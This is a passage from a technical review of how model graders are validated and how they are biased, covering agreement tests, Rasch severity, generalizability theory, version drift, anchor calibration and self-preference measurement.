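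Ikram and colleagues conclude that the grader and the human raters use the scale differently but agree more about the order of the scores. The second rater's scores support this, because the grader matched their order about as well as the first rater did. The evidence from the first rater is weaker, because the grader's rank correlation with that rater was also low, at 0.35. Agreement also varied between traits. The two raters hardly agreed on how specifically students described the context of their task, so their scores couldn't show whether the grader was right about that trait.

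### Can a model grader take a rater's place?

These checks measure agreement without a rule for how much is enough. Other researchers have proposed rules that compare the grader with individual people.

Han and colleagues first require a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three human raters. They then calculate

z = (κ_model − μ) / σ

where κ_model is the average of the grader's kappas with the three people, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the people's kappas with one another. They call a grader "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 54 graders they tested, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent, and both groups pass.

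The people scored 1,994 answers, but σ comes from only three kappas. The rule is also more lenient when those kappas are further apart. If they are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a grader with a kappa of 0.78 has a z of about −2.4 and fails. If they are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the same grader has a z of about −0.5 and passes.

The published z-scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. The human raters' average kappa was 0.801. A grader with a kappa of 0.804 got a z of 1.01, which implies a σ of about 0.003, but one with a kappa of 0.780 got −0.04, which implies a σ of about 0.5. The paper's explanation is that the human average varies with which model grader is in the group, but the formula for that average includes only pairs of human raters. The number of graders that pass also depends on the chosen cut-off, with 18 passing at a limit of 0.5 and 33 at a limit of 1.96.

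Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the grader with each person in turn. Their test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 answers. Suppose three people give an answer 30, 40 and 50, and the grader gives it 38. The researcher sets aside the person who gave 30 and calculates the grader's distance from the other two:

√(((38 − 40)² + (38 − 50)²) / 2) = 8.6

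The same calculation for the person who gave 30 yields 15.8, so the grader is closer. The grader is also closer than the person who gave 50 (5.8 against 15.8), but slightly farther than the person who gave 40 (10.2 against 10.0).

Repeating this for every answer produces two proportions for each person. One, ρ_f, is the share of answers on which the grader was at least as close to the others as the person was. The other, ρ_h, is the share on which the person was at least as close as the grader. The grader beats that person if a t-test supports

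ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of model grading. After a correction for testing several people, the grader passes if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some method of prompting.

The test can pass a useless grader when people's scores are very noisy. Suppose the true positions of the answers have a standard deviation of 10 around an average of 50, and each of three people adds random errors with a standard deviation of 15. A grader that returned 50 for every answer, without reading any of them, would be closer to the other two people than the third person was on about 58% of answers. With 100 answers and an allowance of 0.1, it would pass more often than not. Its scores contain no information about how the answers differ, but they typically have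 smaller errors than one person's scores. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjustment for imbalanced labels, which addresses a similar problem with categories.

The original test also requires the same people to score every answer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. Its software repeatedly resamples the answers and draws at least three human scores for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one human score per answer with the model's, and calculates alpha again. The grader passes if the second alpha plus a margin is higher than the first in at least 95% of the samples. The default margin is 10% of the disagreement among the human scores (1 minus the first alpha), so if the first alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04.

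A grader that always returned 50 would usually fail this test, because alpha corrects for chance. In the example with noisy raters, replacing one of the three people with this grader would lower alpha from about 0.31 to 0.15.

Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of model and dataset, and 71 (35%) passed. When each model used the best of five prompting methods, 95 (47%) passed. Some of this improvement may be luck, since each grader had five chances to pass. Repeating the test on new answers would show how much of the improvement lasts. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass in one study is poor evidence that the model would pass in another.

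Because the test pools all the raters, a grader can pass while matching a small group of them poorly. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group, such as supporters of each party on a political scale. They also advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because the raters then share too little judgement to preserve.

A grader that passes either test is about as useful as one more human rater, which may not be enough to compare two models. One person's random errors average out over many answers, but a bias towards one model doesn't. A grader with such a bias might still agree with people better than a noisy individual does, so researchers also need to compare the grader's average error across the graded models.

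### When more than one score is defensible

Both tests treat each person's score as the only one that person would accept, but a rubric often allows more than one. For example, a careful rater using a sycophancy scale from 1 to 5 might consider both 2 and 3 reasonable for an answer that praises a weak business plan before listing its faults. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) deals with this situation. Suppose people give a 2 to 80% of such answers and a 3 to the rest, while the grader does the reverse. If the choices are independent, the scores match only 32% of the time, although no rater would call any of the grader's scores wrong.

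Guerdan and colleagues recommend that raters mark every score they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. On a scale from 0 to 100, a researcher could ask for the lowest and highest scores a rater would defend, and count how often the grader's score falls between them. The researcher should also report how wide these ranges are, because almost any grader's scores would usually fall between 10 and 90. If the ranges are wide because the rubric is vague, the researcher should rewrite the rubric before testing the grader.

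A grader's scores can distort a comparison between models even when each score is reasonable. In the example, the grader scores answers that praise before they criticise 0.6 points higher on average than people do. A model that often gives such answers would therefore look more sycophantic, relative to one that rarely does, than it would if people scored both.

### Checks beyond agreement

Human raters and a model grader can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both score politeness as sycophancy. Other evidence can help show whether a score measures what it is meant to.

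A known-group check tests whether a grader gives different scores to answers that ought to differ. The steering experiments in *PERSONA* can serve as one. As the steering strength for "outgoing" rose from −1 to +2, the average score from GPT-4.1-mini rose from 23 to 98 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same averages. The evidence is slightly circular, because Feng and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini's scores to choose which layer of the network to steer. The 75-point difference is also much larger than the differences most studies need to detect.

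When a known-group check fails, either the grader or the groups may be at fault. The score for "self-interested" rose only from 5 to 21 at the same steering strengths. Feng and colleagues think the model's safety training counteracted the steering, but a grader that couldn't recognise self-interest would have produced the same result. Their human check supports their explanation, since experts gave this trait an average of 2.38 out of 5 and the grader gave it 2.35.

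Researchers can also include changes that should have no effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered their model with random directions and with vectors built from training answers with shuffled labels. These controls hardly changed the trait scores, while the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large. Random disturbance was therefore not enough to raise the grader's evil scores. For sycophancy, however, the controls lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases. The disturbed model may have become less sycophantic, or the grader may give muddled text lower sycophancy scores.

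Scores should also agree with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that don't involve a model grader. Malik and ElSherief measured their emoji persona by counting emojis, and similar counts could be used to check a grader's scores for any trait with a countable sign. Agreement among the three graders in *PERSONA* is weaker evidence, because model graders can share errors.

Ikram and colleagues compared their trait scores with students' exam results. In one semester, adding ten trait scores to a prediction based on earlier marks raised the share of variance in exam results it explained from 34% to 48%. In the next semester, the share rose only from 20% to 26%, which could have been chance. Prediction formulas fitted to one semester mostly predicted the other semester's results less well than earlier marks alone did. This is weak evidence that the scores measure something lasting,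 but it isn't strong evidence against the grader, since an accurately measured trait may be unrelated to exam results.

A grader's score for one trait should stay the same when only another trait changes. Feng and colleagues held the steering for "outgoing" constant and varied the steering for "compassionate" from −1 to +2. At their chosen layer, the agreeableness score rose from 85 to 98, while the extraversion score rose only from 84 to 86. They present this as evidence that the two vectors are independent. It also suggests that the grader did not count compassion as a sign of being outgoing, although both scores started so high that they had little room to rise.

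Researchers who can't steer a model can edit its answers instead. Putting the minimum-wage answer into plainer words should not change its left–right score, but reversing its recommendation should. A study needs both kinds of edit, because a grader that gives every answer a 50 would pass any test that used only irrelevant edits.

Researchers can use the rubric to choose which edits to try. Malik and ElSherief's rubric for frustration lists "indirect sadness" as a sign, so a grader that follows it might give a high score to an answer that is sad but patient. Their two human raters also agreed least on the frustration persona. Rewriting neutral answers to sound sad but not annoyed would show whether the grader mistakes sadness for frustration. Agreement with the human raters can't show this, because they used the same rubric and may have made the same mistake.

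## Severity, halo and version changes in model graders

Model graders can differ widely in how high they score the same answers, and a new version of a grader can score them differently from the old one. Exam boards have similar problems with human markers, and educational researchers have developed ways to measure these problems. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied these methods to 12 model graders and 2,377 student essays.

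### The many-facet Rasch model

Suppose two graders split a pile of answers between them, and one gives lower scores on average. That grader may be stricter, or may have had the worse answers. If the graders also have some answers in common, the many-facet Rasch model can separate the two explanations. The model, which John Linacre published in 1989, estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the graders together. For answer n, grader j and criterion d, it compares the probability of each score k with that of the score just below it:

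log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − α_j − δ_d − τ_k

Here θ_n is the quality of the answer, α_j is the severity of the grader, δ_d is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ_k is the difficulty of getting from score k − 1 to score k. The answer, the grader and the criterion are the "facets".

Suppose θ is 1.0, δ is 0.2, and the threshold τ between a 3 and a 4 is 0.3. For a grader with a severity of 0, the log odds of a 4 over a 3 are 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 3. If the severity is 1.5, the log odds fall to −1.0, and a 3 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 4.

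As with the Bradley-Terry model, only differences are meaningful, so researchers have to fix the zero point, for example by setting the severity of the human scores to 0.

The basic model assumes that a grader is equally severe with every answer and on every criterion. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) says this assumption may be unrealistic, because a rater may be biased towards some of the people rated. Researchers can test the assumption by adding an interaction term to the formula.

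In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol measured the severity of nine model graders on a hate-speech scale built from human ratings. All nine gave high ratings for hatefulness more readily than the median human. They were even more likely to call a comment hate speech overall than their general severity predicted, but mostly less likely than predicted to give high ratings for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Adjusting all of a grader's scores by the same number could therefore make some of them worse. Reversing the order of the ten questions also cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings by almost half.

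### Twelve graders, 219 points apart

Sunkavalli used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored each essay. The ENEM rubric has five criteria and a total score from 0 to 1,000. The model graders came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each scored every essay three times, but one was unavailable for the English essays.

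Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the main data, though the only evidence for the date is the author's own records. The study is a single-author preprint. All the graders ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock, so some of the differences could come from how Bedrock runs the models.

On the Brazilian essays, the graders' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below. The 219-point difference has a 95% interval of 212 to 226, so it has little to do with the choice of essays. Seven of the 12 graders show the pattern:

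| Grader | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

All 12 correlations were between .47 and .56. A researcher who chose a grader by its correlation could hardly have told Llama 3.3 from Sonnet 4.6, although their scores for the same essay differed by 219 points on average.

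The human scores for these essays come from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters. It is therefore uncertain which graders are too harsh, but the differences between graders are unaffected. The English essays have a better reference because two trained raters scored them. Those raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the model graders' averages covered 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will naturally spread further than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the model graders' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large. Every model grader scored lower than the trained raters on all four sets of English essays.

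Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, also found that model graders were harsh. They tested five open models on three essay collections with two prompts each, and all 30 average scores were below the human scores. The models were harshest on grammar and spelling conventions, where Llama 3.1 70B scored about a full point too low on a scale from 1 to 5. The same model scored content slightly too high in another collection. On persona traits, however, the grader that Ikram and colleagues tested scored higher than both human raters.

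Severity also depends on the task and the prompt. Llama 3.3 was lenient with the Brazilian essays but scored the English ones too low by an average of 19% of the scale. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the graders stayed in nearly the same order of severity in Portuguese (rank correlation .89) but not in English (.56). Kucia and colleagues found that replacing a short prompt with the full rubric reduced Llama 3.1 70B's harshness from 0.39 to 0.05 points in one collection and increased it from 0.66 to 0.83 in another. A correction published for the same model is therefore of little use with a new rubric.

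Sunkavalli also expected that adjusting for severity would change which graders agreed best with people, as measured by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of graders changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could only have detected reversals larger than about 0.11, so this result is weak evidence against an effect. It also covers only the ranking of graders, so severity or interactions could still change a ranking of chatbots.

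### Where the variation comes from

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variance of scores by source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which puts all error into one term. In its simplest form:

total variance = answers + graders + grader × answer + repetition

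Here "graders" stands for severity, "grader × answer" for interaction, and "repetition" for random error between runs. A study with only one run per answer can't separate the last two. For the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Essay question | 836 | 3.5% |
| Grader | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Grader × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Grader × essay question | 245 | 1.0% |
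| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% |

A researcher can use these figures to calculate how much different designs would reduce error. A single score for an essay has a standard error of √(4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877), or 98 points, relative to the average of many such graders. Averaging three runs of one grader shrinks only the last term and reduces the error to 92 points. Averaging one run from each of three graders reduces it to 57.

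The 12 model graders scored the essays about 88 points below the human reference on average, so even a large panel can be wrong on average. Running the graders more times makes their scores steadier but does not correct this error. Nine graders reached a reliability of .80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best grader differed from the human raters by more than the two raters differed from each other.

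Comparing chatbots requires a different calculation, because the researcher wants to distinguish models and not single answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies generalizability theory in this way. Severity drops out if every grader scores every model, and the error variance of a model's average is then roughly

σ²(model × prompt) / prompts + σ²(model × grader) / graders + remaining error / (prompts × graders)

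The smallest difference between two models that a study can reliably detect is about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). Suppose graders favour or penalise particular models with a standard deviation of 3 points on a 100-point scale. With one grader, the smallest detectable difference is at least 8.3 points, even with a million prompts. With four graders, this minimum falls to 4.2 points. Only adding graders reduces the error from this model × grader variation, and it helps only if the graders don't all favour the same model.

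Sunkavalli's variance shares are for student essays, but graders seem to matter about as much for model answers. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports separate estimates for five chatbots on MT-Bench, with differences between graders accounting for 18% to 29% of the variance in each chatbot's scores. Because each estimate covers only one chatbot, it combines grader severity with the model × grader interaction. The figures therefore don't show how much of the grader effect would cancel when chatbots are compared.

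### Compressed scores and regression to the mean

Sunkavalli's model graders seemed to compress the scale, like the invented grader that halved every answer's distance from 50. Their scores averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 points below on the strongest fifth.

But random errors in the human scores would produce the same pattern, through regression to the mean. The essays with the highest human scores include many that a rater happened to overrate. If half the variance of the human scores is random error, essays scored 200 points above average have true scores only about 100 points above average, so a perfect grader would look about 100 points too harsh on them. It would look about 100 points too generous to essays scored 200 points below average.

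Sunkavalli checked for this with the English essays, which have two independent raters, by using the first rater's scores to class essays as weak or strong and comparing the model graders' scores with the second rater's. An essay that the first rater overrated by chance is no more likely than any other to be overrated by the second, so the artefact disappears.

All 11 graders still showed compression on two of the four sets of English essays. Compression was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth, which consists of long narratives. It therefore happens on some tasks, but the figures of +62 and −216 are probably too large.

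Kucia and colleagues report that model scores had a smaller standard deviation than human scores for nearly every trait, and they too call this compression. For grammar in one collection, the standard deviation was 0.54 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.69 for people. But random error widens the spread of human scores, so even a perfect grader's scores would vary less than human scores. The study had only one human reference score per essay, so Sunkavalli's check can't be applied to its data.

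### Halo

A grader's good impression of an essay's argument may lead it to score the grammar too high. High scores on both criteria don't prove this, because good writers tend to be good at both. Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the criterion and the grader's severity. He then measured whether the differences between actual and predicted scores were correlated across criteria. A positive correlation suggests that one impression influenced several scores.

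In the planned comparison, the average correlation was .264 for the model graders and .148 for trained human raters. The difference only just exceeded the margin of .10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. The two groups also used different criteria and graded essays in different languages, Portuguese for the models and English for the humans. The human average combined very different results from two sets of essays (.00 to .07 on one and .26 on the other).

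Sunkavalli then had the model graders score the same English essays as the trained raters, on the same traits, and the result reversed. On one set, the median correlation was .19 for the model graders, against .36 and .47 for the two raters. On the other, it was .37 against .53 and .59. The raters' correlations were higher than before, although their scores hadn't changed, because Sunkavalli had now fitted the Rasch model to people and model graders together. Since the measure depends this much on how the Rasch model is fitted, it can't show whether people or model graders have more halo, and Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

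Scoring each criterion in a separate call seems to reduce halo. When six of the cheaper graders rescored 125 Brazilian essays this way, instead of scoring all five criteria in one call, the median correlation fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six graders showed less halo. This takes five times as many calls, and lower correlations don't guarantee more accurate scores. Still, it seems worth doing in a study that claims a model became more sycophantic but no less coherent, because in a single call one score might affect the other.

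### What changes with a new version

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer graders on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a researcher had scored last year's students with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, the students would have appeared to get worse by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Researchers can't always keep using the old version. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli after it had scored the Brazilian essays but before it had scored the English ones.

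The second null result was for Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with people stays the same. Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and the evidence for the fifth was inconclusive. A researcher who monitors only kappa might therefore notice a new version, but wouldn't know whether its scores had gone up or down.

In an independent study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had model graders score machine-learning research proposals. They used downloaded copies of the open models, so a hosting platform couldn't have changed them unnoticed. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33 standard deviations, so newer graders are evidently not always stricter. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.11 on average, which could have been chance. Two pairs of commercial models also differed in opposite directions,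 with GPT-5.5 stricter than GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's "pro" model more lenient than its "flash" model.

The average change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was small, but Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. Regression to the mean doesn't explain this, because human reviewers' scores determined the thirds and the comparison was between two model graders. Since the change varied with the quality of the proposal, adding a constant to one version's scores can't convert them to the other's.

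Mistral Small 3.2 did worse, giving the same score to 93% of the proposals, even though it wrote a different justification for each and could still list more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores. The same version could still tell good work from bad on a set of code reviews. A grader can therefore fail on one task with one prompt and work properly elsewhere.

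### Calibrating with anchor answers

A researcher can estimate a grader's severity by having it score anchor answers, which already have trusted human scores. The simplest correction subtracts the grader's average error on the anchors from its other scores. Linear equating fits a straight line that converts the grader's scores to the human scale, so it can also correct some compression. Equipercentile equating converts each grader score to the human score at the same percentile, so the grader's median becomes the human median.

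Sunkavalli tried all three on Brazilian essays that had not served as anchors. These tests came after registration, so they are exploratory. With 100 anchor essays, the average results for the 12 graders were:

| Correction | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average offset | 160 |
| Linear equating | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 |

The difference between the offset and the straight line is within the margin of error. With an offset, 10 anchors reduced the error to 167 and 30 reduced it to 162, so most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen.

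The error remaining after calibration is large. A shift of 133 points equals 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, so one standard deviation is about 180 points. A grader that gave every essay the human average would have a root mean squared error of the same size. The graders did slightly worse than this without calibration and only modestly better with it. Noise in the human scores accounts for part of the error.

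Severity matters most when a score decides who passes. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Applying an offset estimated from 100 anchors cut these false fails to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so more than a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. A study that labels every chatbot answer scored below 50 as left-leaning could have the same problem.

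A grader's severity cancels out when the same grader scores both chatbots, so correcting for it with an offset is useful mainly for claims about one model's absolute position or for comparing scores from different graders or versions. In Sunkavalli's simulations, calibrating each version on 100 anchors reduced the spurious 133-point decline to an average change of −0.1 points, and the change was within 13 points of zero in 95% of calibrations.

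Zhang and Yang are less optimistic about simple corrections. They used 24 anchors to fit a straight line from the old version's scores to the new version's, but it failed to predict the average change on other proposals for either Qwen or Gemma. With at least 40 randomly chosen anchors, the line predicted the average change for Qwen but mostly not for Gemma. Even a line fitted to all 220 proposals in the larger set explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. These results are consistent with Sunkavalli's finding that calibration corrects the average but leaves most of the disagreement about individual essays.

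Part of the failure came from the anchors, among which Zhang and Yang had deliberately included clean and flawed examples. The anchors overstated Gemma's average change, which was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on the larger set. They understated GPT's, which was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the larger set. Drawing anchors at random from the kind of answers under study is safer.

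Choosing answers that people find easy to score won't necessarily help either. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to eight people's scores for 1,600 news summaries and another to the scores of 17 open models. They measured how far each set of scores deviated from its Rasch model's predictions. The deviations of people and model graders were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of .09. The model graders were least predictable on factual consistency with the source article, and people on coherence. When Cong and colleagues used only the three expert raters and the seven largest model graders, the correlation between the two groups' estimates of quality rose from .37 to .69, but the correlation between their deviations stayed at .09.

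### Noticing a change of grader

Anchor answers can also reveal that a grader has changed. If a chatbot's average score falls, either the chatbot or the grader may be responsible. The anchor answers stay the same, so a change in their scores can only come from the grader.

Sunkavalli had the old and new versions score the same essays, so that large differences in quality between essays would not affect the comparison, and tested whether the average score difference was zero. For each of four of the five version changes, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting the difference with 20 essays. The fifth, a 19-point change between the two versions of Opus, took about 100 essays to detect reliably. The standard deviation of the per-essay differences ranged from 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. Even at 47, the average of 20 differences has a standard error of about 10.5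 points, so a 19-point change is hard to distinguish from chance.

Kucia and colleagues found that five or ten essays were often enough to show that a grader was biased relative to human scores, though one combination of grader and prompt took 1,460. The low figures are optimistic because the researchers added five essays at a time and stopped as soon as the 95% interval excluded zero. Checking repeatedly makes it more likely that the interval will exclude zero by chance.

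Repeated testing also causes false alarms in continuous monitoring. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated streams of chatbot answers and regularly had the grader re-score an anchor. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new anchor score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The rate was 67% in a second dataset, of summaries.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. There is an account with 1 unit of imaginary money for each direction of change in each criterion, and each new anchor score settles a bet that the grader has changed. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the money is not expected to grow, so each account has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units and triggering a false alarm. Five criteria and two directions make ten accounts, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring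 lasts. In the simulations it was 3%.

This protection requires more anchor scores. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, which raised average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 answers, the method detected the change in only 7% of streams. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five answers, it detected the change in 100% of chatbot-answer streams and 83% of summary streams. Detection still took a median of about 500 answers, or 100 anchor scores. A single paired test of old and new scores is quicker when a researcher knows the date of an update, so continuous monitoring is for updates that the provider doesn't announce.

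Zhang and Yang suggest using about 200 calls on anchors to decide what to do about a new version of a grader. They advise against using the new version if more than half its scores are the same number. If the old and new versions order the answers more differently than two runs of the old version do, they advise re-scoring the earlier answers or keeping the old version. Calibration is enough only if the scores have shifted without much change in order. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data. Under the second test, the order changed in all three open-model families, including Qwen, whose change they describe as mainly a constant shift. For most comparisons of chatbots, re-scoring is simplest if the researcher has kept the original answers.

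## Graders that favour their own model family, long answers or a style

When one grader scores two models, its severity doesn't change the difference between their scores, but a bonus for only one of them does. Model graders may give such a bonus to their own answers (self-preference) or to answers from other models of the same developer or lineage (family preference). They may also favour long answers or a particular style, which helps whichever model writes that way.

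### Better answers or a biased grader

A model that gives its own answers the highest scores may have written the best ones. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that introduced persona vectors, had Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B judge the same pairs of answers, one written by each model. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3% of pairs, while a reference panel of three other model graders preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so if anything Qwen slightly undervalued its own work. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of pairs, would have suggested mild self-preference.

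Chen and colleagues therefore measure self-preference as the win rate a grader gives its own answers minus the win rate the reference panel gives them. The difference is −2.2 points for Qwen. The measure's accuracy depends on the reference panel, which agreed with human raters on 74 of 100 pairs.

It can also make a poor grader look biased. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points for self-preference, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion version, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. But the small model's answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B. If the small model's answers were better 5% of the time and it picked at random, it would choose its own answers 50% of the time and score 45 points, so guessing could explain most of the 41.7.

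A better test also looks at how the grader treats other models' answers of the same quality.

### A regression with human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models, which then graded all the answers on six dimensions, such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people scored every answer with the same rubric, and their average served as the reference. The regression is

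model score = α + δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j × own + λ_F × family + η_d + error

Here δ_j is the severity of grader j, and β_j is how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" equals 1 if the grader wrote the answer, and "family" equals 1 if another model from its family did. At the same human score, the self-bias γ_j is the extra points a grader gives its own answers, and the family bias λ_F is the extra points it gives answers from other models in its family. The term η_d allows for differences between dimensions. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. An answer that people score at 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the grader did.

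GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-bias. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B showed negative self-bias, mostly because it gave its own answers lower scores for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral graders did not.

Noise in the human scores could produce some of this pattern. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28, so by the Spearman-Brown formula the mean of three raters has a reliability of about 0.54. If a grader's own answers really are better than the others, the regression attributes only about 54% of the extra points it gives them for quality to the human scores. The other 46% ends up in γ and looks like self-bias. Strong models would then seem to favour themselves, as GPT-4o did, and weak ones would seem to disfavour themselves,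 as Llama 3 8B did.

GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't fit this explanation, since it was not among the strongest models. The main results also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with averages from graders outside the family. Noise probably inflated the estimates but didn't produce all of them. But all nine models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of which current graders are biased.

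### Tasks with checkable answers

Human noise is not a problem when a program can check the answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two such tests, IFEval, with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where computer code has to pass hidden tests. Twelve model graders gave a yes-or-no verdict on each requirement. For requirements that an answer had failed, the researchers calculated

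self-preference ratio = false passes for own answers / average false passes for unrelated models' answers

where both quantities are rates. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only those for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were clearly so. The ratios varied much more for code, where GPT-5's was 20, GPT-oss-120B's was 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and Qwen 3 235B's was 0.8. GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' faulty code. Its verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall.

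Strong models' remaining mistakes may also be hard for any grader to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 graders had judged them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, neither clearly above 1. Difficulty therefore seems to explain much of GPT-oss-120B's bias but not GPT-5's.

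A model might also pass its own faulty code because it misunderstands the problem both when writing the code and when grading it. It would then pass too many of its own answers even if it did not favour its own style, and disguising the author or the style would not correct the error.

Most free-text answers cannot be checked by a program. To test graders on such answers, Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations, with the majority vote of five model graders as the reference. After subtracting each grader's average deviation from the reference, they found that GPT-5 gave itself an extra 4.6 points out of 100, while Llama 4 Maverick marked itself down by 0.2 points.

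The evidence for family preference on HealthBench is weaker. The two larger Gemma graders gave the smallest Gemma model an extra 3.1 and 4.4 points, which Pombal and colleagues attribute to family preference. But the two Llama graders gave the same model an extra 3.2 and 3.3 points, and the two smaller Qwen graders gave it an extra 4.1 and 4.9, so it seems more likely that many graders were too generous to a weak model. GPT-5 gave GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, 1.5 points less than expected.

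### Crossed panels

The Gemma example shows why it helps to have every grader judge every model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models from 2024. For each of 194 prompts, a grader from each family compared the answers of every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No grader judged its own answers, so the study measures only family preference.

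Comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others can confuse answer quality with bias. Qwen's grader gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support and the other families' answers an average of 46.0%, an apparent bias of 16 points, while Yi's grader had almost none. But the whole panel judged Qwen's answers the best and Yi's the worst, and across the four families this measure of bias had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

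Awuni and colleagues instead compare different graders' support for the same answers:

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's grader | Average support from the other three graders | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

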